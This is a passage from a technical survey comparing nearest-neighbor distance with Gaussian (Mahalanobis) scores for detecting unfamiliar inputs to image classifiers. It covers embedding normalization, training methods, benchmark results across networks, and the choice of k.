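|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.41 | 88.31 | 87.65 |
| Energy | 87.51 | 87.38 | 64.92 |
| ReAct | 88.13 | 88.02 | 62.34 |
| FOLD | 87.81 | 88.65 | 62.23 |

Park and colleagues conclude that full normalization discards useful information about length. But maximum softmax probability did slightly better with the same fully normalized embeddings than without normalization, so the directions alone must still contain enough information to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs about as well as before.

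A more likely explanation is that the energy score barely reflects this information when the logits are small. Suppose a unit-length embedding gives one class a logit of 1 and the other 199 classes a logit of 0. The energy score is 5.307, and lowering the top logit to 0.5 reduces it only to 5.302. Raising the other 199 logits by just 0.01 would change the score by about twice as much. The maximum softmax probabilities for top logits of 1 and 0.5 are 1.35% and 0.82%, which are easy to tell apart. With ten classes, the gap between the energy scores would be 18 times as large, which may be why full normalization did not cause the same harm on CIFAR-10.

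Neighbor distance does not sum terms over classes, so it should not have this weakness. In the same paper's benchmark table, it had an AUROC of 88.52% on ImageNet-200, slightly above the unnormalized energy score. Standard neighbor distance normalizes fully, so this result is no reason to avoid full normalization. An intermediate exponent might still improve it a little.

### Training that shapes directions

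Normalized neighbor distance depends entirely on how a network arranges directions, and some training methods shape this arrangement explicitly. Supervised contrastive loss compares the images in a training batch with one another. For image $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot u_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{u_i\cdot u_a/\tau}}$$

The vectors $u$ are normalized network outputs, so each product $u_i\cdot u_a$ is a cosine similarity. $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same class as image $i$. The parameter $\tau$, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose the batch holds one other image of the same class as image $i$ and two of other classes. If all three have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with image $i$, the loss is 1.10. If the similarity with the same-class image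 rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.04.

The loss applies to the 128 outputs of a small extra network, the projection head, while the neighbor search uses the 2,048-number embedding that the projection head takes as input. The loss therefore arranges these embeddings only indirectly. Sun and colleagues still found that the embeddings worked better than the projection head's outputs on all their test collections, probably because they retain more information.

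On ImageNet, they compared neighbor distance on this network and on one trained with the ordinary classification loss. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.77 | 30.18 |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.88 | 48.99 |
| Places (scenes) | 78.15 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 15.55 |
| Average, as published | 54.68 | 38.47 |

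(The four figures for ordinary training actually average 54.43.) Detection improved a lot on plants and scenes but got worse on textures. The loss function may not be the only cause, because the rest of the training recipe changed too. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 experiment, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. On ImageNet, the contrastive network also classified familiar images better, with 79.1% accuracy compared with 75.1%.

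Müller and Hein's results suggest that higher accuracy does not explain why neighbor distance works better with contrastive training. Their ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate than their contrastive one (80.9% versus 78.7%), but neighbor distance had an FPR95 of 67.8% on the ordinary network and 47.0% on the contrastive one. The FPR95 of maximum softmax probability fell almost as much, from 72.0% to 54.0%. Most of the benefit is therefore not specific to neighbor distance and may come from generally better features.

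Changing the network can help more than contrastive training does. Among the 44 networks, neighbor distance had its lowest FPR95, 25.8%, on a large transformer called EVA-02.

Ming, Sun and colleagues designed CIDER, a 2023 method, with neighbor distance in mind. It represents each class by a direction, called a prototype. One part of its loss pulls embeddings toward the prototype of their own class, and another pushes the prototypes apart. Sun and colleagues say it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than supervised contrastive loss does.

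Prototypes can stay far apart even when there are many classes. With enough dimensions, $C$ directions can all have a cosine similarity of $-1/(C-1)$ with each other, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand. This leaves a lot of empty space between classes, but the space helps only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs into it.

The directions of a trained network's feature vectors can also be adjusted without retraining. When Sun and colleagues applied ReAct's capping to the contrastive network's embeddings, the average FPR95 of neighbor distance fell from 38.47% to 26.45%. Capping reduces coordinates that are far too large, which changes the vector's direction. Dividing by the length cannot correct these coordinates because it scales every coordinate by the same factor.

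### When classes form clusters that are too tight

Ordinary classification training, if it continues long enough, also pulls the embeddings of each class toward their mean and spreads the class means out as evenly as possible. Researchers call the end state neural collapse. With ten classes, a fully collapsed network's training embeddings differ in only nine independent directions, even if each embedding has 512 numbers.

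Neighbor distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones only if the unfamiliar inputs are farther from their neighbors, so tight familiar clusters are not enough. Suppose familiar inputs are typically 10 degrees from their neighbors and unfamiliar ones 30 degrees. If further training shrinks these angles to 2 and 6 degrees, the ranking stays the same. If it shrinks them to 2 and 1 degrees, the detector fails, even though the familiar clusters are equally tight in both cases. This can happen because features that only set unfamiliar inputs apart do not reduce the training loss.

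*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression behind neural collapse helps classification but leaves networks unable to detect simple unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on images from a single domain.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* tested the effect of tightening more directly by comparing CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without CenterLoss, an extra penalty that pulls embeddings toward their class centers. The penalty tripled the paper's measure of how compact the classes are, from 2.5 to 7.5, and slightly raised classification accuracy. But average AUROC on unfamiliar inputs fell from 94.83% to 93.66%, with the largest drop on house numbers, from 93.72% to 91.63%.

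This is weak evidence. The comparison used one training run of each kind, and the averages of five CenterLoss runs ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so a difference of 1.17 points could easily be chance. The detector also used a Gaussian score rather than neighbor distance, and combined it with two other signals in a small network trained partly on house numbers. One of the paper's explanations is that tight clusters make it harder to estimate the spread of the features, which would harm a Gaussian score but not neighbor distance.

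Supervised contrastive training also makes classes more compact, and detection improved in the networks that Sun and colleagues trained with it. Compactness on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how well neighbor distance will work, because it does not show where the network places unfamiliar inputs.

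## Neighbor distance against a Gaussian model

A Gaussian detector stores the mean of each class and how widely the training embeddings spread around their class means, rather than the embeddings themselves. It flags an input that is far from every mean relative to that spread. Lee and colleagues proposed this detector in 2018, and papers on neighbor distance usually treat it as the main alternative. Neighbor distance did much better in the 2022 tests, but the Gaussian model has done better in most later ones, especially when it also uses normalized embeddings.

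### The Mahalanobis score

The detector needs class labels for the training data. It computes one mean per class and a single covariance matrix, which pools the deviations from the class means over all $C$ classes:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean, and the familiarity score, are

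$$d_c(x) = \bigl(\phi(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\phi(x)-\mu_c\bigr), \qquad S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

Müller and Hein point out that the score is based on two assumptions: the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution, and all classes have the same covariance matrix. If both hold, the logarithm of a class's density at $\phi(x)$ is $-d_c(x)/2$ plus a constant that is the same for every class. The class with the nearest mean then has the highest density, and a limit on the distance accepts the inputs whose embeddings lie inside identical ellipsoids, one around each class mean.

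Janiak and colleagues write the distance as a sum over the principal directions of $\Sigma$:

$$d_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a_i}{\lambda_i}$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the squared offset from the class mean in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. Directions in which familiar inputs vary least count the most. For example, an offset of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the distance if the variance is 1, but 9 if the variance is 0.01.

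### Shape and yardstick

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* places the two detectors at opposite extremes because the Gaussian model assumes a specific distribution and neighbor search assumes almost nothing. This difference concerns the shape of the region each detector accepts, but the detectors also measure distance differently. Neighbor distance counts every direction equally, while Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its spread. Comparing only the two standard detectors therefore doesn't show which difference caused the result.

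Two made-up examples in the plane, without normalization, show how each difference can matter. In the first, a class has two clusters, centered on (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each cluster has four stored embeddings, one each to the left, right, top and bottom of its center, at a distance of 0.5. The class mean is (0, 0), in the empty space between the clusters, so an unfamiliar input there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most familiar score possible under the Gaussian model.

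In the second example, a class forms a long, flat band with stored embeddings at (−3, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (3, 0.1). The variance is 5 along the band and 0.01 across it. A new member of the class at (2, 0) falls between stored embeddings and is 1.00 from the nearest one. An unfamiliar input at (1, 0.8) lies well off the band but is only 0.90 from a stored embedding, so neighbor distance wrongly ranks it as more familiar than the class member. Mahalanobis distance ranks the two correctly, because 0.8 is eight standard deviations across the band.

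| Example | Input | Neighbor distance (k = 1) | Mahalanobis distance | Neighbor distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | Familiar (3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Two clusters | Unfamiliar (0, 0) | 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Flat band | Familiar (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Flat band | Unfamiliar (1, 0.8) | 0.90 | 8.01 | 7.06 |

The last column uses neighbor search, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the data, but scales distances by the Gaussian model's covariance. It gives the right order in both examples. The rescaling step, called whitening, multiplies every embedding by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that the Euclidean distance to a class mean equals the Mahalanobis distance. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) whitens embeddings in the same way, but measures distances to the class means and the overall mean instead of searching for neighbors.

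Neither Sun and colleagues nor Müller and Hein tested neighbor search on whitened embeddings. This combination may work less well than the examples suggest, because whitening scales up the directions with the least variance, and many of these may contain only noise.

### The case for neighbors in 2022

Sun and colleagues objected to the normality assumption. They applied the Henze-Zirkler test, which checks whether a set of vectors could come from a multivariate normal distribution, and it rejected normality for each class at the 5% level. This is good evidence that the Gaussian model is not exactly right, but little evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, because with thousands of embeddings per class, such a test can reject normality over departures too small to matter.

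Their detection results were a stronger argument. On every network in the following table, neighbor distance had the lower average FPR95 (in percent).

| Familiar data and training | Neighbor distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 29.15 | 37.94 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.07 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 54.68 | 87.43 |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 38.47 | 63.24 |

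Sun and colleagues attribute the Gaussian score's weakness on ImageNet to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make the normality assumption less plausible.

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the Gaussian score did better than the neighbor score on three of the five test collections, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% compared with 27.97% for neighbors. Its average was worse because its FPR95 was very high on the other two, at 67.73% on LSUN-C and 83.50% on Places365.

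The Gaussian score's 87.43% on ImageNet is also unusually high. Its FPR95 was at least 97% on the plants and both collections of scenes, slightly worse than random guessing. Later studies got much better results with the Gaussian score on other ResNet-50 networks, although their test images were partly different. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report nearly equal results, 44.58% for the Gaussian score and 42.73% for neighbors. Müller and Hein report clearly better results for the Gaussian score, 49.5% against 67.8% for neighbors.

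### How vector length distorts the Gaussian model

Müller and Hein investigated why the Gaussian score works well on some networks and fails on others. They mainly suspected the length of the embeddings. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, nearly all vectors have about the same length, because the squared length concentrates around the squared length of the mean plus the sum of the variances. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths of the training embeddings varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

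A shared covariance matrix fits poorly when classes differ in spread. Suppose the embeddings of one class have a length of about 40 and a standard deviation of 8 in every direction, while those of an equally large class have a length of about 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The shared variance is (64 + 4)/2 = 34, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8. This is too strict for the class with long vectors and far too lenient for the class with short ones. An embedding of length zero is only 10/5.8 = 1.7 standard deviations from the mean of the class with short vectors. After scaling every embedding to unit length, the two classes have about the same spread, roughly 0.2 in directions perpendicular to their means.

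Müller and Hein found this leniency in the SwinV2 network. They rescaled only the embeddings of unfamiliar images. The detector accepted none of these images when they doubled the embeddings' lengths, and all of them when they halved the lengths or shrank the embeddings to the zero vector.

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its length before estimating the means and the covariance matrix, and does the same for new inputs. To measure the effect on the fit, they computed the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, then averaged it over directions and classes. In the SwinV2 network, normalization reduced this average from 0.26 to 0.12, which means the typical difference fell from about 51% to 35%. FPR95 on the hand-checked NINCO images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

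The same change also removed a weakness on simple artificial images. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 test sets of such images, including noise and plain colors, which any good detector should reject. On three networks, the original Gaussian score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5, 10 and 14 of these sets. The normalized version stayed below 10% on all 17 sets for all three networks.

Ghosal and colleagues had already normalized the embeddings for their Mahalanobis baseline in 2023, citing earlier evidence that this helps. Müller and Hein added a detailed explanation and a much larger test.

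### Results across many networks

Three studies compare the detectors on ImageNet with the same five unfamiliar test sets. The figures are average FPR95 in percent.

| Study | Networks | Neighbor distance | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein | 44 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Janiak and colleagues | 12 | 40.1 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| *MahaVar* | 3 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 47.4 |

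In the largest study, the Gaussian score had a lower FPR95 than neighbor distance on 35 of the 44 networks even without normalization, and on all 44 with it. Neighbor distance used normalized embeddings throughout, so comparing it with the unnormalized Gaussian score gives it an advantage unrelated to the shape of the accepted region.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which networks are tested. It averages 14 percentage points in Müller and Hein's study but only 4 in that of Janiak and colleagues, who tested only transformers. Among the 44 networks, the gap was smallest on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, where FPR95 was 47.0% for neighbors and 44.5% for the normalized Gaussian score. Without normalization, the Gaussian score's FPR95 on this network was 95.5%. The large advantage that Sun and colleagues found for neighbors on contrastive features therefore disappeared when both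 scores used normalized embeddings.

### Why results on vision transformers conflict

The results disagree most for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. Sun and colleagues reported a lower FPR95 for neighbor distance than for the Gaussian score on all four test collections, with averages of 38.0% and 63.2%. Park and colleagues found the opposite on a ViT-B/16, with 54.45% for neighbor distance and 39.34% for the Gaussian score.

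The name ViT-B/16 specifies the network's design but not its trained weights. Müller and Hein tested six sets of weights for this design, and the nearest-neighbor score beat the original Gaussian score on three. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Weights | Neighbor distance | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.6 | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| AugReg | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
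| AugReg2 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| MIIL | 45.0 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| CLIP | 35.6 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| AugReg, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 65.5 | 49.6 | 48.0 |

AugReg is a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. The AugReg and AugReg2 networks started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the learning rates and augmentations used in the final stage of training on ImageNet-1k. Yet the Gaussian score's FPR95 was more than twice as high on AugReg2. Müller and Hein found that vector lengths varied little in the AugReg network, whose embeddings were already close to normally distributed, but varied strongly in AugReg2. A small change in training can therefore determine which of the two standard detectors performs better. Normalization makes the Gaussian score much less sensitive to such changes, and the normalized version outperformed the neighbor-distance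 score with all six sets of weights.

Different weights may not explain the whole conflict. Chen and colleagues say they followed Sun and colleagues in using the officially released ViT-B/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The closest match in the table is probably the network with the original weights, where the Gaussian score was ahead by about 8 points. The test images also differ. Two of Sun and colleagues' four collections consist of scenes, but none of Müller and Hein's five do.

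### Where the normalized Gaussian score does not win

Normalization made the Gaussian score worse on three of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two were AugReg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which had little to gain because their vector lengths were already similar. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, where average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near test sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far ones, probably because length had helped identify the far images. Neighbor distance, which also discards length, had an FPR95 of 54.2% on the far sets.

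Results on the small CIFAR photographs are more mixed. Müller and Hein tested eight networks on CIFAR-100 and found an average FPR95 of 50.9% for neighbor distance, 52.5% for the original Gaussian score and 44.1% for the normalized one. On a ResNet-34, however, neighbor distance and the normalized Gaussian score were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 74.5%. On the ordinary DenseNet-101 of Ghosal and colleagues, neighbor distance beat the normalized Gaussian score by about 10 points.

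Neighbor distance also did better than the normalized Gaussian score on CIFAR-10 in *MahaVar*'s tests, with an AUROC of 91.8% compared with 90.8% and an FPR95 of 45.7% compared with 49.6%. In the same tests, the normalized Gaussian score did better on both measures on CIFAR-100.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* reports an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 for a detector that uses a Gaussian model, compared with 89.7% for neighbor distance. This is weak evidence about which distance works better, because the Gaussian detector also used two other signals and learned from images of house numbers, which made up one of the three test sets.

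### Class means or rescaled directions?

An ablation in *MahaVar* helps to separate the effect of using class means from the effect of rescaling the directions. It includes a detector that measures Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, apparently on the same normalized embeddings. This detector uses class means, unlike neighbor distance, but does not rescale the directions as the normalized Gaussian score does. The ablation averages results over three ImageNet networks.

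| Detector | Compared with | Directions rescaled? | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor distance | Stored embeddings | No | 83.36 |
| Distance to class mean | Class means | No | 87.39 |
| Normalized Mahalanobis | Class means | Yes | 87.75 |

Replacing neighbors with class means raised AUROC by 4.0 points, and rescaling added only 0.4. On these networks, then, most of the Gaussian model's advantage came from the class means rather than the covariance matrix. Class means may work better because an unusual or mislabeled training image barely moves them, but makes nearby inputs look familiar in a neighbor search. Another possible reason is that class means use the labels, which plain neighbor distance ignores. The study does not test these explanations, and three networks are too few to show how much rescaling matters in general.

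The weight a score gives to low-variance directions may matter a great deal for some networks. Janiak and colleagues calculated the Gaussian score from only some of the principal directions, starting with either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance ones. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k achieved its best FPR95 mainly with the low-variance directions, which contribute almost nothing to an ordinary Euclidean distance.

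In other networks, these directions contain mostly noise. *ReMaD* (2026) argues that this can happen when a large pretrained network computes many features irrelevant to the familiar data. Familiar embeddings then occupy only a small part of the feature space, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in the rest. The paper proposes building the inverse covariance matrix from fewer directions.

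Dropping directions can also make the detector rank inputs in the wrong order. In the flat-band example, removing the low-variance direction leaves only the position along the band. The unfamiliar input would then be 0.45 standard deviations from the mean and the familiar one 0.89, so the detector would rank the familiar input as more unfamiliar. Low variance alone does not show whether a direction is useful, because usefulness also depends on the unfamiliar inputs.

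### Two extensions of the Gaussian score

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the original score is highly effective on far unfamiliar inputs but often fails on near ones. Its alternative, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings together and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian:

$$d_c^{\text{rel}}(x) = d_c(x) - d_0(x)$$

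Here $d_0(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, with the overall covariance matrix. If all class means coincide in some principal direction, its contributions to the two distances are equal and cancel. The score therefore depends mainly on directions that separate the classes. This can help with a near unfamiliar input, which may look ordinary in other respects.

Subtraction helped much less once the embeddings were normalized. Averaged over Müller and Hein's 44 networks on the near ImageNet sets, it lowered FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% without normalization. With normalization, FPR95 was 52.9% for the ordinary Gaussian score and 53.3% for the relative one.

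*MahaVar* adds information about the classes that are not nearest. A familiar embedding is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the means vary a lot. An unfamiliar one tends to be moderately far from all of them. The score rewards high variance among these distances:

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(x)\bigr]$$

It uses normalized embeddings, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. With four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, an input with distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9 has a variance of 12 and a score of 0.2. An input with distances of 1, 3, 3 and 3 has a variance of 0.75 and a score of about −0.9. The normalized Gaussian score would treat the two inputs as equally familiar.

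On ImageNet, the extra term lowered average FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. Variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%, so it works only as a supplement. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar had almost the same FPR95 as neighbor distance (45.6% against 45.7%) but a slightly lower AUROC (91.1% against 91.8%).

The gain on ImageNet is modest, and it depends on choosing $\alpha$ using unfamiliar images. The paper uses values between 0.05 and 0.1, chosen on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the five test sets. The original and normalized Gaussian scores have no such setting to tune.

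The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a familiar input has a higher variance than an unfamiliar one when ordinary distances replace Mahalanobis distances. One condition is that the unfamiliar embedding is nearly at right angles to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, its cosine similarity to every mean must be below about 0.03 in absolute value, even in the most favorable case. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions would almost certainly fail this condition, because the largest of its 1,000 similarities would typically be about 0.07. The theorem covers very few unfamiliar inputs, so the case for the score depends on the experiments.

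### When neighbors remain the better choice

Neighbor distance has a clear advantage when a class consists of several separate groups, as in the two-cluster example. A class called "vehicle" might contain cars, boats and aircraft, with a mean that resembles none of them. Ordinary classification training reduces this problem by pulling each class together, so the problem is more likely with broad labels or a pretrained network that never learned the classes. A model with several Gaussians per class could also fit such groups, but Müller and Hein note that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have so far failed.

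Neighbor search also works without labels. A Gaussian model without labels must give up the class means, for example by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training data. The 2023 comparison by Park and colleagues includes such a detector, SSD. Neighbor search had a lower FPR95 than SSD on three of the four networks.

| Network | Neighbor distance, FPR95 (%) | Single Gaussian, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
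| ResNet-50 | 42.73 | 40.94 |
| MobileNet | 74.24 | 77.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.45 | 59.74 |
| RegNet | 31.26 | 40.64 |

A third case is a small training set. A covariance matrix for embeddings with $m$ numbers has $m(m+1)/2$ separate entries, or about 295,000 for $m = 768$. The pooled matrix has an inverse only if the number of training examples is at least $m$ plus the number of classes. With five classes of 100 images each, at most 495 of the 768 directions have any measured variance, so the detector would have to divide by zero in the others. Neighbor distance needs only k stored examples to give a score, and DN2 did well with ten.

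Adding a small constant to every variance makes the covariance matrix invertible, and Chen and colleagues do this to stabilize their estimates even with 200,000 training images. As the constant grows, the detector weights all directions more equally, until it is in effect measuring Euclidean distance to the class means. With little data but reliable labels, using that Euclidean distance directly is a sensible alternative to neighbor search because it needs no covariance matrix.

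## Choosing k

Unlike the standard Gaussian score, neighbor distance requires choosing the number of neighbors, k. With a small k, the detector can recognize inputs from small groups of training examples, but a single odd example in the bank can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. A large k removes that weakness and makes the distance vary less by chance, but inputs from small groups start to look unfamiliar. The density error bound reflects part of this trade-off, since one of its terms grows with k and the other shrinks.

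### Stray examples, duplicates and small groups

Suppose the embeddings of a bank of cat photographs lie on a circle. Six ordinary cats are at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and three hairless cats are at 120, 122 and 124 degrees. The bank also contains a photograph of an aeroplane, mislabeled "cat", at 60 degrees. The k-th neighbor distances for three new inputs are as follows.

| New input | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
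|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat at 13° | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Hairless cat at 121° | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Aeroplane at 61° | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

With k = 1, the aeroplane looks more familiar than the ordinary cat because the stray is right next to it. With k = 5, the stray no longer matters, but the hairless cat looks the least familiar because it has only three similar stored examples. Only k = 3 makes both cats look much more familiar than the aeroplane.

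In general, k should be larger than the number of strays of any one kind, and no larger than the smallest group that should count as familiar. If the bank held three copies of the stray photograph, no k would satisfy both conditions, so duplicates are worth removing before choosing k.

Plain neighbor distance ignores labels, so a stray image like the aeroplane does harm because of what it shows. A cat mislabeled "dog" only makes other cats look familiar, which is correct. Real datasets do contain strays like the aeroplane. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 mislabeled images in ImageNet's validation set, and the training set probably has similar ones.

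### The 2022 search and the size of a class

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k: 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values equal 1% of the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10 (5,000), 40% in CIFAR-100 (500) and about 78% in ImageNet (about 1,280 on average). The shares differ too much to suggest a general rule. The candidates are also far apart, so although 1,000 did better than 500 and 3,000 on ImageNet, the best k could be anywhere between those two.

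Class size matters because a class with 500 stored examples can supply at most 500 neighbors. If those are the closest stored examples to an input, the 501st neighbor must belong to another class. The distance to that neighbor depends on how far away the other classes are, which can reverse the ranking.

If k is larger than the number of stored images in a class, the detector can rank a familiar input as less familiar than an unfamiliar one. Suppose two classes of 500 images have unit-length embeddings that have collapsed to two points at right angles, one for each class. A new member of one class is about 0 from its own class and 1.41 from the other. An unfamiliar input halfway between the classes is 0.77 from all 1,000 stored embeddings. For any k up to 500, the distance to the kth nearest neighbor is about 0 for the familiar input and 0.77 for the unfamiliar one, so the detector ranks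 them correctly. From k = 501 onward, the familiar input's distance is 1.41, so the detector ranks it as less familiar.

Real classes are rarely so isolated. The smallest ImageNet classes have only 732 training images, yet k = 1,000 gave the best results, likely because many ImageNet classes closely resemble others. More than 100 of them are dog breeds, so when k exceeds the number of beagle images, a beagle's remaining neighbors are probably other hounds that are only slightly farther away.

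### Scaling k with the bank

The best k also depends on how much of the training data the bank contains. If a ball around an input holds 1,000 stored embeddings and we keep a random 1% of the bank, the same ball will hold about 10. Using k = 10 with the smaller bank therefore measures roughly the same distance as using k = 1,000 with the full one. The smaller bank has only about 13 images per class, so if k stayed at 1,000, the neighbors would have to come from at least roughly 70 classes.

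Sun and colleagues scaled k in proportion to the size of the bank, and their search over values of k supports this. The best k was 1,000 with the full ImageNet bank and 10 with 1% of it. The smaller count is less precise, because a ball that holds 10 points on average will typically hold between 7 and 13.

### Why some later papers use k = 1 or 3

In its comparison of detectors, *MahaVar* chose k from 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. It picked 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and 3 for all three ImageNet networks. The bank was a random 1% of the training set, so these values are not directly comparable with the much larger ones from 2022. Scaled up to a full bank, they correspond to about 300, 100 and 300.

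*A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models* (Mannix and Bondell, 2023) used k = 1 with the full training set as the bank, so bank size does not explain every small k.

| Paper | Familiar data | Stored images per class | k | k as a share of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| *MahaVar* | CIFAR-10 | about 50 | 3 | 6% |
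| Mannix and Bondell | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| *MahaVar* | CIFAR-100 | about 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Mannix and Bondell | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | about 1,280 | 1,000 | 78% |
| *MahaVar* | ImageNet | about 13 | 3 | 23% |

After scaling, *MahaVar*'s values are within a factor of about six of the 2022 values, larger for CIFAR-10 and smaller for the other two datasets. Its search could not have found a much smaller optimum, because k = 1 in a 1% bank corresponds to about k = 100 in a full one. On CIFAR-100, k = 1 was picked, so an even smaller share of a class might have worked better.

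A small k is also less risky when the bank is a small random sample of the training set. If the full set contains 20 strays of one kind, a 1% sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

Mannix and Bondell cite Sun and colleagues for the claim that k = 1 with the full training set generally works best. But Sun and colleagues' 2022 paper reports that the best k for the full ImageNet training set was 1,000. Still, k = 1 can work. Using it with the unmodified embeddings of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, Mannix and Bondell report an AUROC of 95.8% on the near test sets for CIFAR-10 and 89.9% on those for CIFAR-100. These figures do not show whether a larger k would have done better.

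The features may partly explain this, though the idea is untested. DINOv2 learned from a broad collection of images without class labels, so nothing in its training pulled all cat pictures together. A class may then consist of many small groups of similar pictures, and the closest picture may be more informative than the 50th. Contrastive training with labels gathers each class into one compact group, which makes a large k safer.

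The distance metric cannot explain the difference. *MahaVar* uses cosine distance, as do Mannix and Bondell, and it gives the same ranking as the Euclidean distance in the 2022 paper.

### What a poor k costs

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues plotted FPR95 against k for banks of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training data, averaging over four test collections. With the full bank, FPR95 was lowest at k = 1,000 and higher at both very small and very large values. The lowest FPR95 was similar for all four banks. Sun and colleagues do not state by how many percentage points a poor choice of k raises FPR95.

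*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) compared k = 1 with k = 50 on CIFAR-10, both for single networks and for a detector that combines several of them. The choice of k affected the results less than combining the networks did. With either value of k, the combined detector significantly outperformed the best rival method.

A small k may do little harm because the distance to even the nearest neighbor varies little by chance when the embeddings have a high intrinsic dimension. If the density around an input is roughly constant and the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the k-th neighbor distance has a relative standard deviation of about $1.28/d$ for k = 1 and $0.14/d$ for k = 50. These values are 64% and 7% in two dimensions, but only 9% and 1% in 15 dimensions, because a small change in distance there corresponds to a large change in the number of points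 enclosed.

Chance variation is therefore a fairly weak reason to use a large k with deep features, and strays are a better reason. A k that is too large can do more damage, because it can rank inputs in the wrong order, as in the example with two collapsed classes.

### Choosing k without unfamiliar data

Choosing k by its error rate requires some unfamiliar inputs, real or artificial. The threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs for every k, so only the error rate on unfamiliar inputs depends on k.

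Sun and colleagues say they chose k with the validation method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. That method uses artificial unfamiliar inputs. One set is pure noise, with every pixel drawn at random. The others are altered familiar images:

- the average of two images, either arithmetic or geometric
- an image cut into 16 patches and put back together in the wrong order
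- an image with speckle noise
- an image with its color channels shifted and reordered
- an image with some or all of its colors inverted

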